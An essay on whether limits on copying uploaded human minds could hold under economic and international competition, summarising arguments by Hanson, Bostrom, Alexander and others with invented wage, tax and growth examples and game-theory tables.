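# Could a limit on copying uploaded minds last under competition?

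## What uploaded minds are and what a limit on copying would restrict

An upload is a human mind reproduced as software from a detailed scan of a brain. Nobody has made one, but economists and philosophers have argued about them for three decades, largely because software, unlike a person, can be copied and run by anyone with a spare computer. If an upload could do paid work, so could each of its copies. Some writers have therefore considered rules to limit the number of copies, and they disagree about whether such rules could survive when anyone who broke them stood to profit.

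### How an upload would be made

In principle, engineers could reproduce a brain without understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares the task to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" would be the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit responds to its neighbours, and a record of which units one particular brain contains, what state each is in, and how they connect. A computer that ran the models together, using the recorded states and connections, should then respond to the world much as the original brain did.

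Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) lists the physical steps of uploading. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Image-processing software would then reconstruct a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and a computer would simulate the mapped network using models of its basic elements. Slicing destroys the brain, so this kind of uploading leaves no biological original.

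An uploaded mind is an emulation of a person's mind, which requires more than imitating their behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most recent survey of the field, distinguishes an emulation, which produces a system's outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match those outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none. Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate dispute. Hanson sets it aside because an upload would act as if it felt, and many people would believe it.

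### How far the work has come

No laboratory has recorded the activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's individual neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts reached about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Wiring maps are further along, though complete ones exist only for very small animals. The newest, of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026 and covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest comparable map of human tissue covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

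"We have not uploaded flies", the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote after the male fly map prompted a wave of virtual-fly stunts. Headlines have suggested otherwise. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain to a simulated body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains how much that model has to assume. Every neuron has the same firing threshold and time constant. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the modellers fitted by trial and error. Of these quantities, a wiring map contains only the number of synapses.

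A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The survey's companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For human brains, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says a few decades. People who worked on the survey were involved in both forecasts, so the two are not independent. The hardest obstacle may be that recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell seems infeasible for the foreseeable future. Builders would have to infer how neurons behave from how they look, which nobody can yet do reliably.

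### What copying involves

Copying means starting a second running instance of an upload. A machine reads the state of one upload and writes it into blank hardware while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, with the same memories and habits, but drift apart as each has its own experiences. Some writers call this forking. Storing a backup that never runs is not copying in this sense, and neither is moving an upload from one computer to another.

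Copying an uploaded mind differs from having a child in ways that matter for any attempt to control copying. Bostrom notes that a human couple can produce about one child a year, and that the child needs roughly a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. The child must also be trained for a job, whereas a copy of a contract lawyer, to take Hanson's example, starts with the lawyer's skills. The pace of copying would depend on how fast factories could make hardware and on whether anyone would pay for it. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less.

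The upload also wouldn't need savings to make a copy, because a lender could buy the copy's hardware and take repayment out of the copy's wages. Hanson expects some uploads to accept copies that begin life in debt, provided the copy would still find its life worth living.

All of this assumes that human-like labour is still worth buying. Hanson assumes that uploads arrive before anyone can build human-level AI at a competitive price, and he says that the age of uploads would end once someone did. If human uploads are still a few decades away, his assumption requires that no one build such AI before then.

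### Forms a limit could take

A limit on copying is any rule that keeps the number of copies below what would be profitable. The main possible rules differ considerably in what they allow people to do.

| Rule | What it forbids | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on uploading | Scanning a brain to make an upload | Copying any uploads that already exist, unless a further rule covers them |
| Ban on copying | A second running instance | One running instance of each upload, at any speed, plus stored backups |
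| Quota | Copies beyond a fixed number | Every copy up to that number |
| Licence | Copying without permission | Whatever copies the licensing body approves |
| Tax | Copying without paying | Any copy that earns more than its tax and running costs |
| Required endowment | Starting a copy without giving it a set sum | Any number of copies, for those who can fund them |

Hanson expects frightened voters to favour bans, but he would rather politicians taxed uploads and copies and gave the money to the people who lost out. Bostrom also compares bans with taxes, for a related practice in which uploads hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules. He considers a ban crude and wasteful because it would stop the practice even where it was most useful, whereas a tax would let those uses continue. The same reasoning applies to copying. But a tax limits numbers only while it exceeds the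 profit on an extra copy, so if cheaper hardware raised that profit, the tax rate would have to rise too. A required endowment works differently, by preventing copies from starting life on borrowed money.

Any rule that limits only the number of uploads also has a loophole. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of hardware to run an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, over a wide range. One upload at a thousand times human speed would then cost about as much as a thousand at ordinary speed, and for many jobs it might do about as much work. Hanson expects minds to grow too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, which would pass in months at that speed. But the upload could then stop and restart from an earlier backup, without two instances ever running at once. A government that wanted to restrain the supply of labour would therefore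 have to control speed or hardware as well as numbers.

### Reasons for wanting one

The reason for limiting copying that affects the most people is its effect on wages. Hanson predicts that unrestricted copying would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy, for ordinary humans as well as for uploads.

A welfare state could not make up the difference by promising every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying. Bostrom points out that such a programme "would very quickly go bankrupt" even with stellar economic growth. If one claimant's copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 weeks, about as many as there are people alive today. The price of hardware would normally slow such growth, but the guaranteed income would help to pay for the hardware. Settling other planets would not help for long, because even expansion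 at the speed of light adds resources far more slowly than repeated doubling adds claimants. The argument rules out combining unlimited copying with a payment per head, but a society could still allow unlimited copying and pay a fixed sum to each copy family, meaning all the copies descended from one person.

Elections raise a similar difficulty. Under one person, one vote, anyone who could afford a million copies could cast a million votes, and slow copies would cost little to run. Hanson expected the principle to need substantial change. In his later book, he considers weighting votes by how fast each mind runs, which would require intrusive monitoring. Here too, changing the voting rule might solve the problem without a limit on copying.

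Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies tortured into slavery. He later argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, but that would not stop people who torture for other reasons. Nearly every upload would support a rule against stealing minds. A cap on the number of copies would be harder to enforce, because it would also prohibit copies that everyone involved had agreed to. Those agreed copies might still face poor and laborious lives. Hanson compares the choice to that of parents who prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure, and does not count it as a harm to the people who make it. Bostrom is more worried, because he fears that competition could leave room for little except work.

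### How wide and how long

A limit on copying could be local, binding the members of one society while others copy freely, or global, binding everyone able to copy. A local limit would be enough for some purposes, because a country can decide who votes in its elections and who draws its guaranteed income. A local limit would protect wages much less well, because uploads can work from anywhere with a good connection. To protect wages, a country that banned copying would also have to keep out the services of copies running abroad.

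Competition between societies is a further problem. Bostrom argues that a power that restrained its own population to give it a better life would lose ground to powers that cared only about output. Selection, meaning the growth in numbers or wealth of whoever multiplies fastest, whether or not anyone wants that result, would then act between powers instead of within them. He concludes that control would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A decade earlier, Hanson thought that a world government or strong agreements among states might hold uploading back, but that without either, a ban in one country would only delay it.

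How long the limit must last depends on its purpose. If the aim is to give workers time to shift from relying on their earning power to owning shares or land, a few decades would be enough, and possibly more than enough. Extrapolating from earlier economic eras, Hanson suggests that the whole age of uploads might last only a year or two, with the economy doubling in less than a month. However, he mostly assumes lightly regulated markets, and an effective limit would itself slow that growth. If the aim is to stop selection from reshaping what people are like, a limit that expires after fifty years would only delay the change. The limit would have to last indefinitely, through changes in government, technology and values, whereas history can show only that many restrictions have held for decades.

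### The collective action problem

A group faces a collective action problem when each member does better by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to limit copying, and each must decide whether to keep to the agreement. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters; a higher number is a better result for that state.

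| | B keeps the limit | B copies |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A copies** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by copying. If B copies, A gets 1 by keeping the limit and 2 by copying. A therefore does better by copying whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both copy and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken, and foreseeing the outcome does not help either state avoid it.

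The table assumes that both states would prefer a world in which neither copied. Hanson would dispute that, because he thinks free copying with sensible taxes and investments could make almost everyone richer. If he is right, the lower-right square is the best one, and the limit is not worth having.

If the table is right, the parties need some way to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for copying would be enough. A would then get 2 or 0 from copying and 3 or 1 from keeping the limit, depending on what the other state does. Repetition might also work. If the two states face the same choice every year, and each responds to copying by copying too, a state that breaks the limit first gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every year after that. This deters a state only if the other side would notice the breach and still be strong enough to respond, which is not guaranteed when a population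 can double in days.

When there are many parties, they also face the question of who punishes a defector. Bostrom describes a million people who all want the same good preserved but each contribute nothing, because no single contribution makes a visible difference. Enforcing a limit on copying poses the same problem, because every state would gain if a defector were punished but would rather another state did the punishing.

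## The case that any limit would break down

Much of the pessimism about limits on copying goes back to a few pages of Hanson's 1994 essay. In his scenario, a long series of small decisions, each reasonable for the person who makes it, leads to a population explosion that nobody planned.

### How a few willing uploads set the wage

Hanson begins with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start with only her skills. Hanson thinks she might well agree if the copy's wages, after any loan repayments, were enough to make its life worth living.

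Her feelings about having copies around then shift the figure, since she might enjoy their company or resent competing with them for work. Either way, she accepts a copy if the expected income is above some threshold and refuses if it is below. She and her copies apply the same reasoning to each further copy, so they stop only when wages have fallen to that threshold.

Hanson admits that most uploads might reject this reasoning. But his argument needs only a few who accept it, because they can supply as many lawyers as the market will take by copying themselves. Wages for all lawyers, including those who never made a copy, then fall close to the lowest wage that any one competent upload will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has gone up, and copies of the same person now make up a large share of the profession.

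Several things would slow this down. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson expects programmers to face competition from them before janitors do. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time, but if no upload knew a trade, a lender could pay for one to learn it and then copy the trained version. Copies of one person also think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades, though in contract law a large group of standardised workers might build a reputation more easily.

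### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose 1,000 contract lawyers each earn 100 a day, and the wage depends on the number of lawyers, N, as follows:

wage = 100 × (1,000 / N)^0.5

Quadrupling the number of lawyers halves the wage. Hardware for one upload costs 10 a day, and an upload will work only if it keeps at least 5 a day for itself. An extra copy is therefore worth making as long as the wage is above 15. The wage falls to 15 when 1,000 / N equals 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, which makes N about 44,400.

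| Lawyers at work | Daily wage | Total daily wages | Wage left after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 | 40 |
| 11,100 | 30 | 333,000 | 20 |
| 25,000 | 20 | 500,000 | 10 |
| 44,400 | 15 | 667,000 | 5 |

Total wages rise more than sixfold while the individual wage falls by 85 percent. About 444,000 of the final 667,000 goes on hardware.

Suppose a strict limit holds the number of lawyers at 1,000. One illicit copy would barely move the wage, so it would earn almost 100 a day, or 90 above its hardware cost. The copy would keep 5 of that, leaving 85 for whoever paid for it. If illicit copying raised the number of lawyers to 25,000, the next copy would earn only 10 above its hardware cost. Breaking the limit therefore becomes more profitable as more people obey it.

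This result does not depend on the particular wage formula. If the wage were inversely proportional to the number of lawyers, copying would stop at about 6,700 lawyers and total wages would not rise, but the first illicit copy would still earn 90 above its hardware cost.

The example depends on competition among the people who make copies. In a footnote, Hanson says there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. Such a conspiracy would amount to a private limit on copying. If one copy family supplied every lawyer and wanted the largest total income after costs, it would stop at about 11,100 copies and a wage of 30, because any further copy would reduce the others' income by more than it added. If two families each chose how many copies to make, the wage would fall to 20, and with ten families it would fall to just under 16.

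Hanson expects some families to centralise their copying decisions to control prices, but he thinks very little competition would be enough to undo this. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that wages would fall to the cost of hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it took to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. The wage in the example would indeed fall to 15 if two families undercut each other on price instead of each choosing a number of copies.

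### What selection does to restraint

The argument so far assumes that every upload has a fixed idea of the lowest wage worth living on. If people's values were fixed, wages might settle well above subsistence, since few people today who would make productive uploads would agree to work for so little. Their reluctance would limit copying. Hanson expects this limit to fail because copying passes on values almost perfectly, whereas a child may reject a parent's outlook.

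Suppose one upload in a thousand will copy at low wages, and these uploads keep doubling while the others make no copies. After ten doublings the two groups are about the same size, and after twenty the willing outnumber the unwilling by about a thousand to one, without anyone changing their mind. Hanson thinks lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. He also mentions that someone could alter an upload with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and try again from the same starting point until it worked. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

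Hanson expects the long-run winners to be uploads whose spending, on copies, skills or even leisure, brings their lineage the highest return. Uploads who made copies because they liked having them around would become numerous for a while, then lose out to those who invested more carefully. Lawyers' leisure, for example, would survive only if it made them sharper. Attitudes to death would also shift, because an upload who thinks losing a copy is no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take gambles that others refuse.

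The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought Hanson had not followed this reasoning far enough. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, Caplan asked, why wouldn't they choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life? Such people would hardly miss the leisure that a limit on copying was meant to protect. But workers who serve their employers without complaint would presumably also keep to a limit if their employers did, so selecting them leaves the decision with the employers.

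Selection weakens restraint that depends on people's own preferences, but it would not necessarily break an enforced limit. It works only if some lineages multiply faster than others, and a ban that stopped all copying would prevent that. Selection could still work slowly under a loose quota, or through breaches of a strict one.

A commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online list of ways Hanson's predictions might fail, compares the problem to cell division. Cells in a body could divide until they ran out of food, but chemical signals limit their division, and the immune system kills most of those that keep dividing anyway. The commenter thinks a society might contain runaway reproduction indefinitely if it added controls faster than people found ways around them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since bodies do get cancer, and a body has to control its cells for only one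 lifetime.

### Three ways an imposed limit could fail

Hanson predicts that willing uploads would keep copying "if not forcibly prevented". He then considers what would happen if governments tried to stop them, and his essay contains three reasons to think the governments would fail.

The most direct argument is that, without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, if one country banned copying, another would allow it. Hanson thinks the delay would also do harm. Computers would keep improving during the ban, so copies would be cheaper when copying began. If the cost of hardware in the example fell from 10 a day to 1, copying would continue until the wage reached 6 and about 278,000 lawyers were at work, instead of 44,400. He expects a late transition to be more sudden, with more risk of military and social upheaval. He also expects it to be more unequal, because the earliest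 uploads would have a bigger advantage over latecomers.

Copying might also go on in secret. Hanson says this could happen even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography, but he doesn't estimate how much. A small breach of the limit would have little effect. Ten hidden lawyers among 1,000, for example, would lower the wage by about half a percent. People would have to hide copies by the thousand to defeat the limit.

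The third reason is that selection could change who has to uphold the limit. If the rules allow some copying, a growing share of voters, officials and police will come from the lineages that copy most readily, and they may see little point in the rules. This follows from Hanson's account of how values would change, though he does not present it as a threat to the law itself.

These reasons support the claim that a limit fails if nobody enforces it or if it covers only some countries, but not that every limit must fail. Against a binding worldwide limit, Hanson argues only that people might copy minds secretly and that values might gradually change, and he does not show that either would be enough to break it.

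### How Hanson's later work changes the claim

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson still makes an exception for a coordinated world. He says strong global coordination could stop people from creating uploads for every job that would repay the hardware, but it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He also replaces the "few" willing uploads of 1994 with about 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs, helped by about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. At that point he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities. His variations on the main scenario include stronger global governance and laws that restrict copying.

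He is more skeptical of local limits. In the io9 interview, given while he was writing the book, he considered minimum wage laws for uploads, which raise the same problem as a limit on copying. He said a jurisdiction could force wages up but would be at a disadvantage against others. The further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would run hidden copies of themselves, and stopping them might take "draconian" enforcement. If most places were slow and cautious about uploads, the few that welcomed them would soon dominate the world.

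Hanson's point that low wages make slavery less profitable is also an argument against limits. He said in the same interview that, historically, high wages tempted slavers. In the example, an owner who paid only for an enslaved copy's hardware would collect 90 a day under the strict limit and 5 under free copying, so a limit meant to save uploads from poverty would make enslaving them far more profitable.

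Elsewhere Hanson applies the argument to all of humanity's descendants, uploaded or not. In a passage that *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes, he points out that an income that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the 10^70 atoms of our galaxy. Groups with unusually large families, such as the Hutterites, would outgrow the economy "unless strong central controls prevent it". Hanson made the same exception in 1994, in different words.

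He also seems willing to grant that some local limits could last. In what appears to be his comment on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, he accepts that strong defences might let a nation limit its own population and keep a high median income, but replies that the median for the whole world could still be low.

In *Why Excess Regulation?*, Hanson (2026) described a world of competing nations, firms and cultures that differ in how quickly they find and adopt better-adapted practices. He wrote that the faster ones would tend to tame the slower if they all influenced each other equally. The title suggests that slow-moving regulators often win anyway, which fits poorly with his earlier expectation that competition would weed out jurisdictions that regulate too much.

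### Alexander's general version

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, treats the upload economy as one case of a wider pattern he calls a multipolar trap. People compete for some goal, and one of them discovers how to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Competitors who refuse to do the same die out. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, so nobody is ahead and all of them have lost what they gave up. His examples include fish farms that pollute a shared lake, arms races, and governments that cut taxes to attract business.

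Alexander also suggests that such traps have not already ruined everything because of spare resources, the physical limits of human bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. He fears that technology will weaken these protections, and copying uploads could weaken the first two. Copying can use up spare resources by multiplying the people who need them. It also gets around the body's need for rest. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as an upload that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen.

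The remaining option is coordination. Alexander considers an authoritarian state that suppresses competition within its borders, but concludes that it probably couldn't compete with foreign societies that had no such constraints. Hanson raised the same difficulty about a ban in one country.

Alexander shows that Hanson's argument is of a familiar kind, but he adds no new evidence about copying, and the wider pattern is open to dispute. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that he seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 percent selfish would change the outcome. It also points out that most real dilemmas repeat. This is a good answer for fish farmers who have to share a lake for years, but it helps less with copying, because defectors can multiply. If one lawyer in a thousand breaks the limit, the other 999 can protect wages only if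 they are prepared to stop her as well as obey the limit themselves.

### Finney's worry about the copies

Hanson doubts that a limit on copying would be worth having even if it could last. The programmer Hal Finney questioned this in *Upload Economics*, a mailing-list thread (July 2000). In comparing uploads with parents, Hanson had assumed that uploads who make many copies prefer the result. Finney replied that they might not like where their choices led. Each might prefer a world with 1,000 copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning 1,000 dollars each. Yet each might agree to make one or two more copies, perhaps because someone paid for them, which would lower the wages of all the rest. The uploads would be trapped in poorer lives while everyone else benefited.

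Hanson (2000), in *Upload Economics*, replied that the harm Finney described is what economists call a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that comes only through prices. Unlike a factory that pollutes a river, a new lawyer who lowers the price of legal work destroys nothing. Other lawyers lose money that their clients keep, so these effects cancel out and the new lawyer's work is a net gain. Hanson concluded that, with some redistribution, allowing uploads would leave every creature, upload or not, better off. He thought that people who object to larger populations mainly have to fall back on an ethical rule, such as maximizing average wealth however small the population.

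The example supports his claim about the total. If the formula gives what clients would pay for each additional lawyer, then increasing the number of lawyers from 1,000 to 44,400 costs the original lawyers 85,000 a day and saves clients about 567,000 a day. The clients could compensate the original lawyers in full and still be about 482,000 a day better off.

But no redistribution could give all 44,400 lawyers the old wage. Raising their pay from 15 a day to 100 would take almost 3.8 million a day, several times what the clients gained. Almost all the copies are better off only in the sense that living on 15 a day, 10 of which goes on hardware, is better than not existing. Finney and Hanson disagree about whether that is the right comparison, and calculating gains and losses cannot settle their disagreement.

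Hanson conceded in 1994 that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone, and could fail again. After a conversation with Hanson in 2011, Caplan summed up what they agreed on as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots" (Econlib, 2011). Biological humans would own land, capital and robots, so they would stay rich, as the economist Julian Simon had expected of growing populations. The robots, by which Hanson means uploads, would live near subsistence, an outcome very close to the one Finney feared.

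Hanson does not think subsistence would be miserable for an upload. In *The Age of Em*, he says uploads need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime, and could spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable virtual realities. But he expects them to work perhaps twelve hours a day, which would leave little time for leisure.

### Would a tax hold where a ban would not?

Hanson prefers a tax on copies to a ban because it would reduce wealth much less. Under a tax, the economy would grow more slowly than with free copying, but faster than without uploads. The table adds a daily tax on each working upload to the same example. A copy's wage must now cover its hardware, its minimum need and the tax, so copying stops at a higher wage.

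| Daily tax per upload | Lawyers at work | Daily wage | Daily revenue | Daily gain from hiding a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,400 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 20 | 125,000 | 5 |
| 15 | 11,100 | 30 | 167,000 | 15 |
| 85 | 1,000 | 100 | 85,000 | 85 |

A tax of 5 works much as Hanson would hope. It raises 125,000 a day, enough for the government to replace the entire 100,000 that the original lawyers used to earn between them. Someone who hides a copy gains only 5 a day, compared with 85 under the strict limit. After subtracting the cost of each lawyer's hardware and minimum needs, the tax loses about 6 percent of the value that free copying would produce, while a strict limit of 1,000 loses about 72 percent.

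Keeping the number at 1,000, though, would require a tax of 85, and hiding a copy would then pay exactly as well as breaking the ban. The temptation to cheat depends on how far a rule holds numbers below the level they would reach without it, whether the rule is a tax or a ban. A low tax creates much less temptation because it allows most of the copying. That is fine if the purpose is to compensate people who lose their jobs, but a tax of 5 does little to protect wages or stop selection, since 25,000 lawyers are still competing at a fifth of the old wage.

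The government would also have a reason to cut a high tax. In the example, lowering the tax from 85 to 15 would increase the number of lawyers elevenfold and nearly double revenue.

Other countries would add to the pressure. If one country charged 15 a day and its neighbour charged 5, owners would run their copies in the neighbouring country and sell the work across the border. The first country would then be under pressure to cut its charge, and Alexander counts this kind of tax-cutting race among his traps. It could instead tax its own residents whenever they bought an upload's work, wherever the upload was running. That would protect its revenue, but it would not limit copying for customers elsewhere.

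Hanson acknowledged that his proposed tax on uploads, counted per copy, takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. In the example, the copies hand over the money, but each still has 5 a day left after hardware and tax, as it would have had without the tax. Clients bear the cost through higher prices, and some copies are never made. Uploads who were already working when a tax was introduced might resent it more. Hanson warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads, and against treating them as property, because sharply segregated groups have tended to rebel. His warning would apply to a tax high enough to work as a strict limit on copying.

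One reader in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that only very strongly enforced rules against reproduction could keep everyone well off, and that enforcing them would probably require a singleton. Another suggested making each copy family responsible for supporting its own members, however many it created. That would be easier to enforce, and it would discourage people from creating copies that couldn't support themselves. But it wouldn't reduce the number of lawyers in the example, because each of the 44,400 earns enough to cover its own costs.

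## The case that only a single world authority could keep a limit

Hanson made an exception for a world under strong central control, but he said little about what such control would involve and showed no enthusiasm for it. Bostrom built his 2004 essay around the same exception. He argued that if competition between uploads were leading to a terrible outcome, people could avoid it only by controlling their own evolution, and that only a singleton could do that.

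### The futures Bostrom wants to avoid

Bostrom describes two possible futures. In one, uploads gradually stop doing their own thinking. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts buys time on an arithmetic module. It then hires a language module, and finally it hands its personal decisions to a module that scans its goals and manages its assets. An upload that still does these things itself is like a hobbyist who grows his own vegetables, and more efficient rivals outcompete it. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth. In the other future, workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because those who kept time for friendship, music or sport were outcompeted.

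In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom again raised the fear of an economy without consciousness. Assadi (2025) recounts his concern that digital minds might lose consciousness altogether if it gave them no economic advantage, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether choice or competition will shape the long run.

Bostrom doubts that uploads would keep joking and dancing to impress one another, as a peacock does with its tail. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. An upload could prove its abilities by letting an auditor inspect its mind, which would probably take far fewer resources. Some displays also have no value in themselves. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs, for instance, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth in public.

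Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to either future by default, and he offers his conclusion only for the case where it does.

### Why weeding out the fast copiers would fail

If the danger comes from minds that multiply faster by giving up what others value, a society could try to prevent such minds from existing. Bostrom grants that technicians could eliminate accidental changes by checking each copy against the original several times before running it. But an upload can also change by learning, aging, adding abilities or absorbing someone else's ideas, and nobody could foresee all the results. To rule them out, a society might have to ban personal experiment and social reform, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

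The attempt would fail anyway if the first uploads included anyone eager to copy themselves. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to make more. Those people would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to arrange that.

Screening people before scanning them might be a milder measure, but it would still need worldwide enforcement, because every country with a scanner would have to apply the test. Those who failed could live out ordinary lives without becoming uploads. The test would have to catch every eager copier, since just one could found a huge copy family, and it would do nothing about uploads who changed their minds later.

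That leaves the second option, which is to change the rules so that fast copiers no longer do best. Bostrom calls this modifying the fitness function. He points out that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine who prospers and who has children. A heavy tax on copies, for example, could mean that an upload that had made a thousand copies was no better able to make more than an upload that had made none.

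Bostrom is concerned about minds and machines that care only about output if they would take over the niches in which people with wider interests can live. He wouldn't try to eliminate the others, many of which would be useful. Robots without feelings that owned property might even increase the resources available to everyone else.

He also doubts that ordinary markets would protect such people, even though they could spend their own money on the lives they wanted. More productive rivals might rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass laws in the rivals' favour. The group's descendants might also lose interest in anything but output, and if more people changed in that direction than in the other, the group would eventually vanish even if no one attacked it.

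### Why one restrained power would fall behind

A single country could make all these rules for itself, but Bostrom objects that selection would then act between countries instead of within them. In an invented example of how quickly this could happen, two powers start with equal economies. One allows free copying and doubles its output every month, close to the pace Hanson imagines for an upload economy. The other limits copying and doubles its output every two months.

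| Months | Output with free copying | Output with a limit | Limited power's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 1.5% |

After a year the power that limits copying is 64 times as rich as when it began, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen to 1.5 percent. Whether this counts as defeat depends on what its people wanted. Bostrom distinguishes between groups that lose their resources and die out, and groups that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He doubts that a group of the second kind could keep its property forever. Even if it could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because its rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. But that is a loss to the world more than to the group. Citizens who wanted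 only good wages and free evenings at home might be content with 1.5 percent if nobody could take it from them.

Bostrom says that powers that expect rivals to overtake them may drop their restraint well before that happens, so changes that would otherwise take a long time could begin at once.

The same example shows why the leaders of the restrained power would hurry to lift the limit. Suppose they believe that a rival four times their size could conquer them, and the rival would reach that size in four months. If they lift the limit after two months, the rival is already twice as large and stays twice as large, because both economies now grow at the same rate. If they lift it on the first day, the two remain equal. Each month of restraint leaves them permanently further behind, so if they are going to give up the limit eventually, they should do it immediately.

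This anticipation effect depends on what leaders believe, so a false report that a neighbour was copying in secret could end a limit that everyone had been keeping. But foresight can also help a limit survive, since a power that expects prompt retaliation has little to gain by going first. Leaders who foresee the results of a race also have a good reason to negotiate before anyone has an upload to copy.

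### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's answer to competition between powers is a singleton, a single power at the top. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can accept less than its maximum output without losing ground. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

His 2004 essay lists several forms that a singleton could take. The table adds how each might keep a limit on copying.

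| Form | Who would decide | How it might limit copying |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic world government | Voters and their representatives | Laws, inspectors and courts |
| World dictatorship | One ruler or ruling group | Orders backed by force |
| Benevolent superintelligent machine | An AI far more powerful than anyone else | Control over the hardware that runs uploads |
| Stable alliance of leading powers | The members together | Joint inspection and joint punishment of any defector |
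| Shared moral code | Nobody in particular | Upbringing, and a general readiness to punish offenders |

A moral code counts as a singleton only if it includes ways to keep itself stable and enforce itself. Bostrom also imagines a minimal singleton that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives and lets them experiment, because it could still step in later if a development turned dangerous.

A list this broad might make Bostrom's claim true by definition. If any arrangement that reliably made everyone obey a worldwide limit counted as a singleton, then "only a singleton could keep a worldwide limit" would mean only that a limit lasts if something makes everyone obey it. That would not help anyone choose between building a world government and signing a treaty.

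Part of the claim holds despite the objection, because some arrangements clearly fall outside the definition. In his paper, Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he lists three conditions that might prevent such a future. A world government, meaning a body with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere, would be a singleton. Strong coordination among separate states might or might not be one, and Assadi admits that the boundary is blurred. For example, he isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789).

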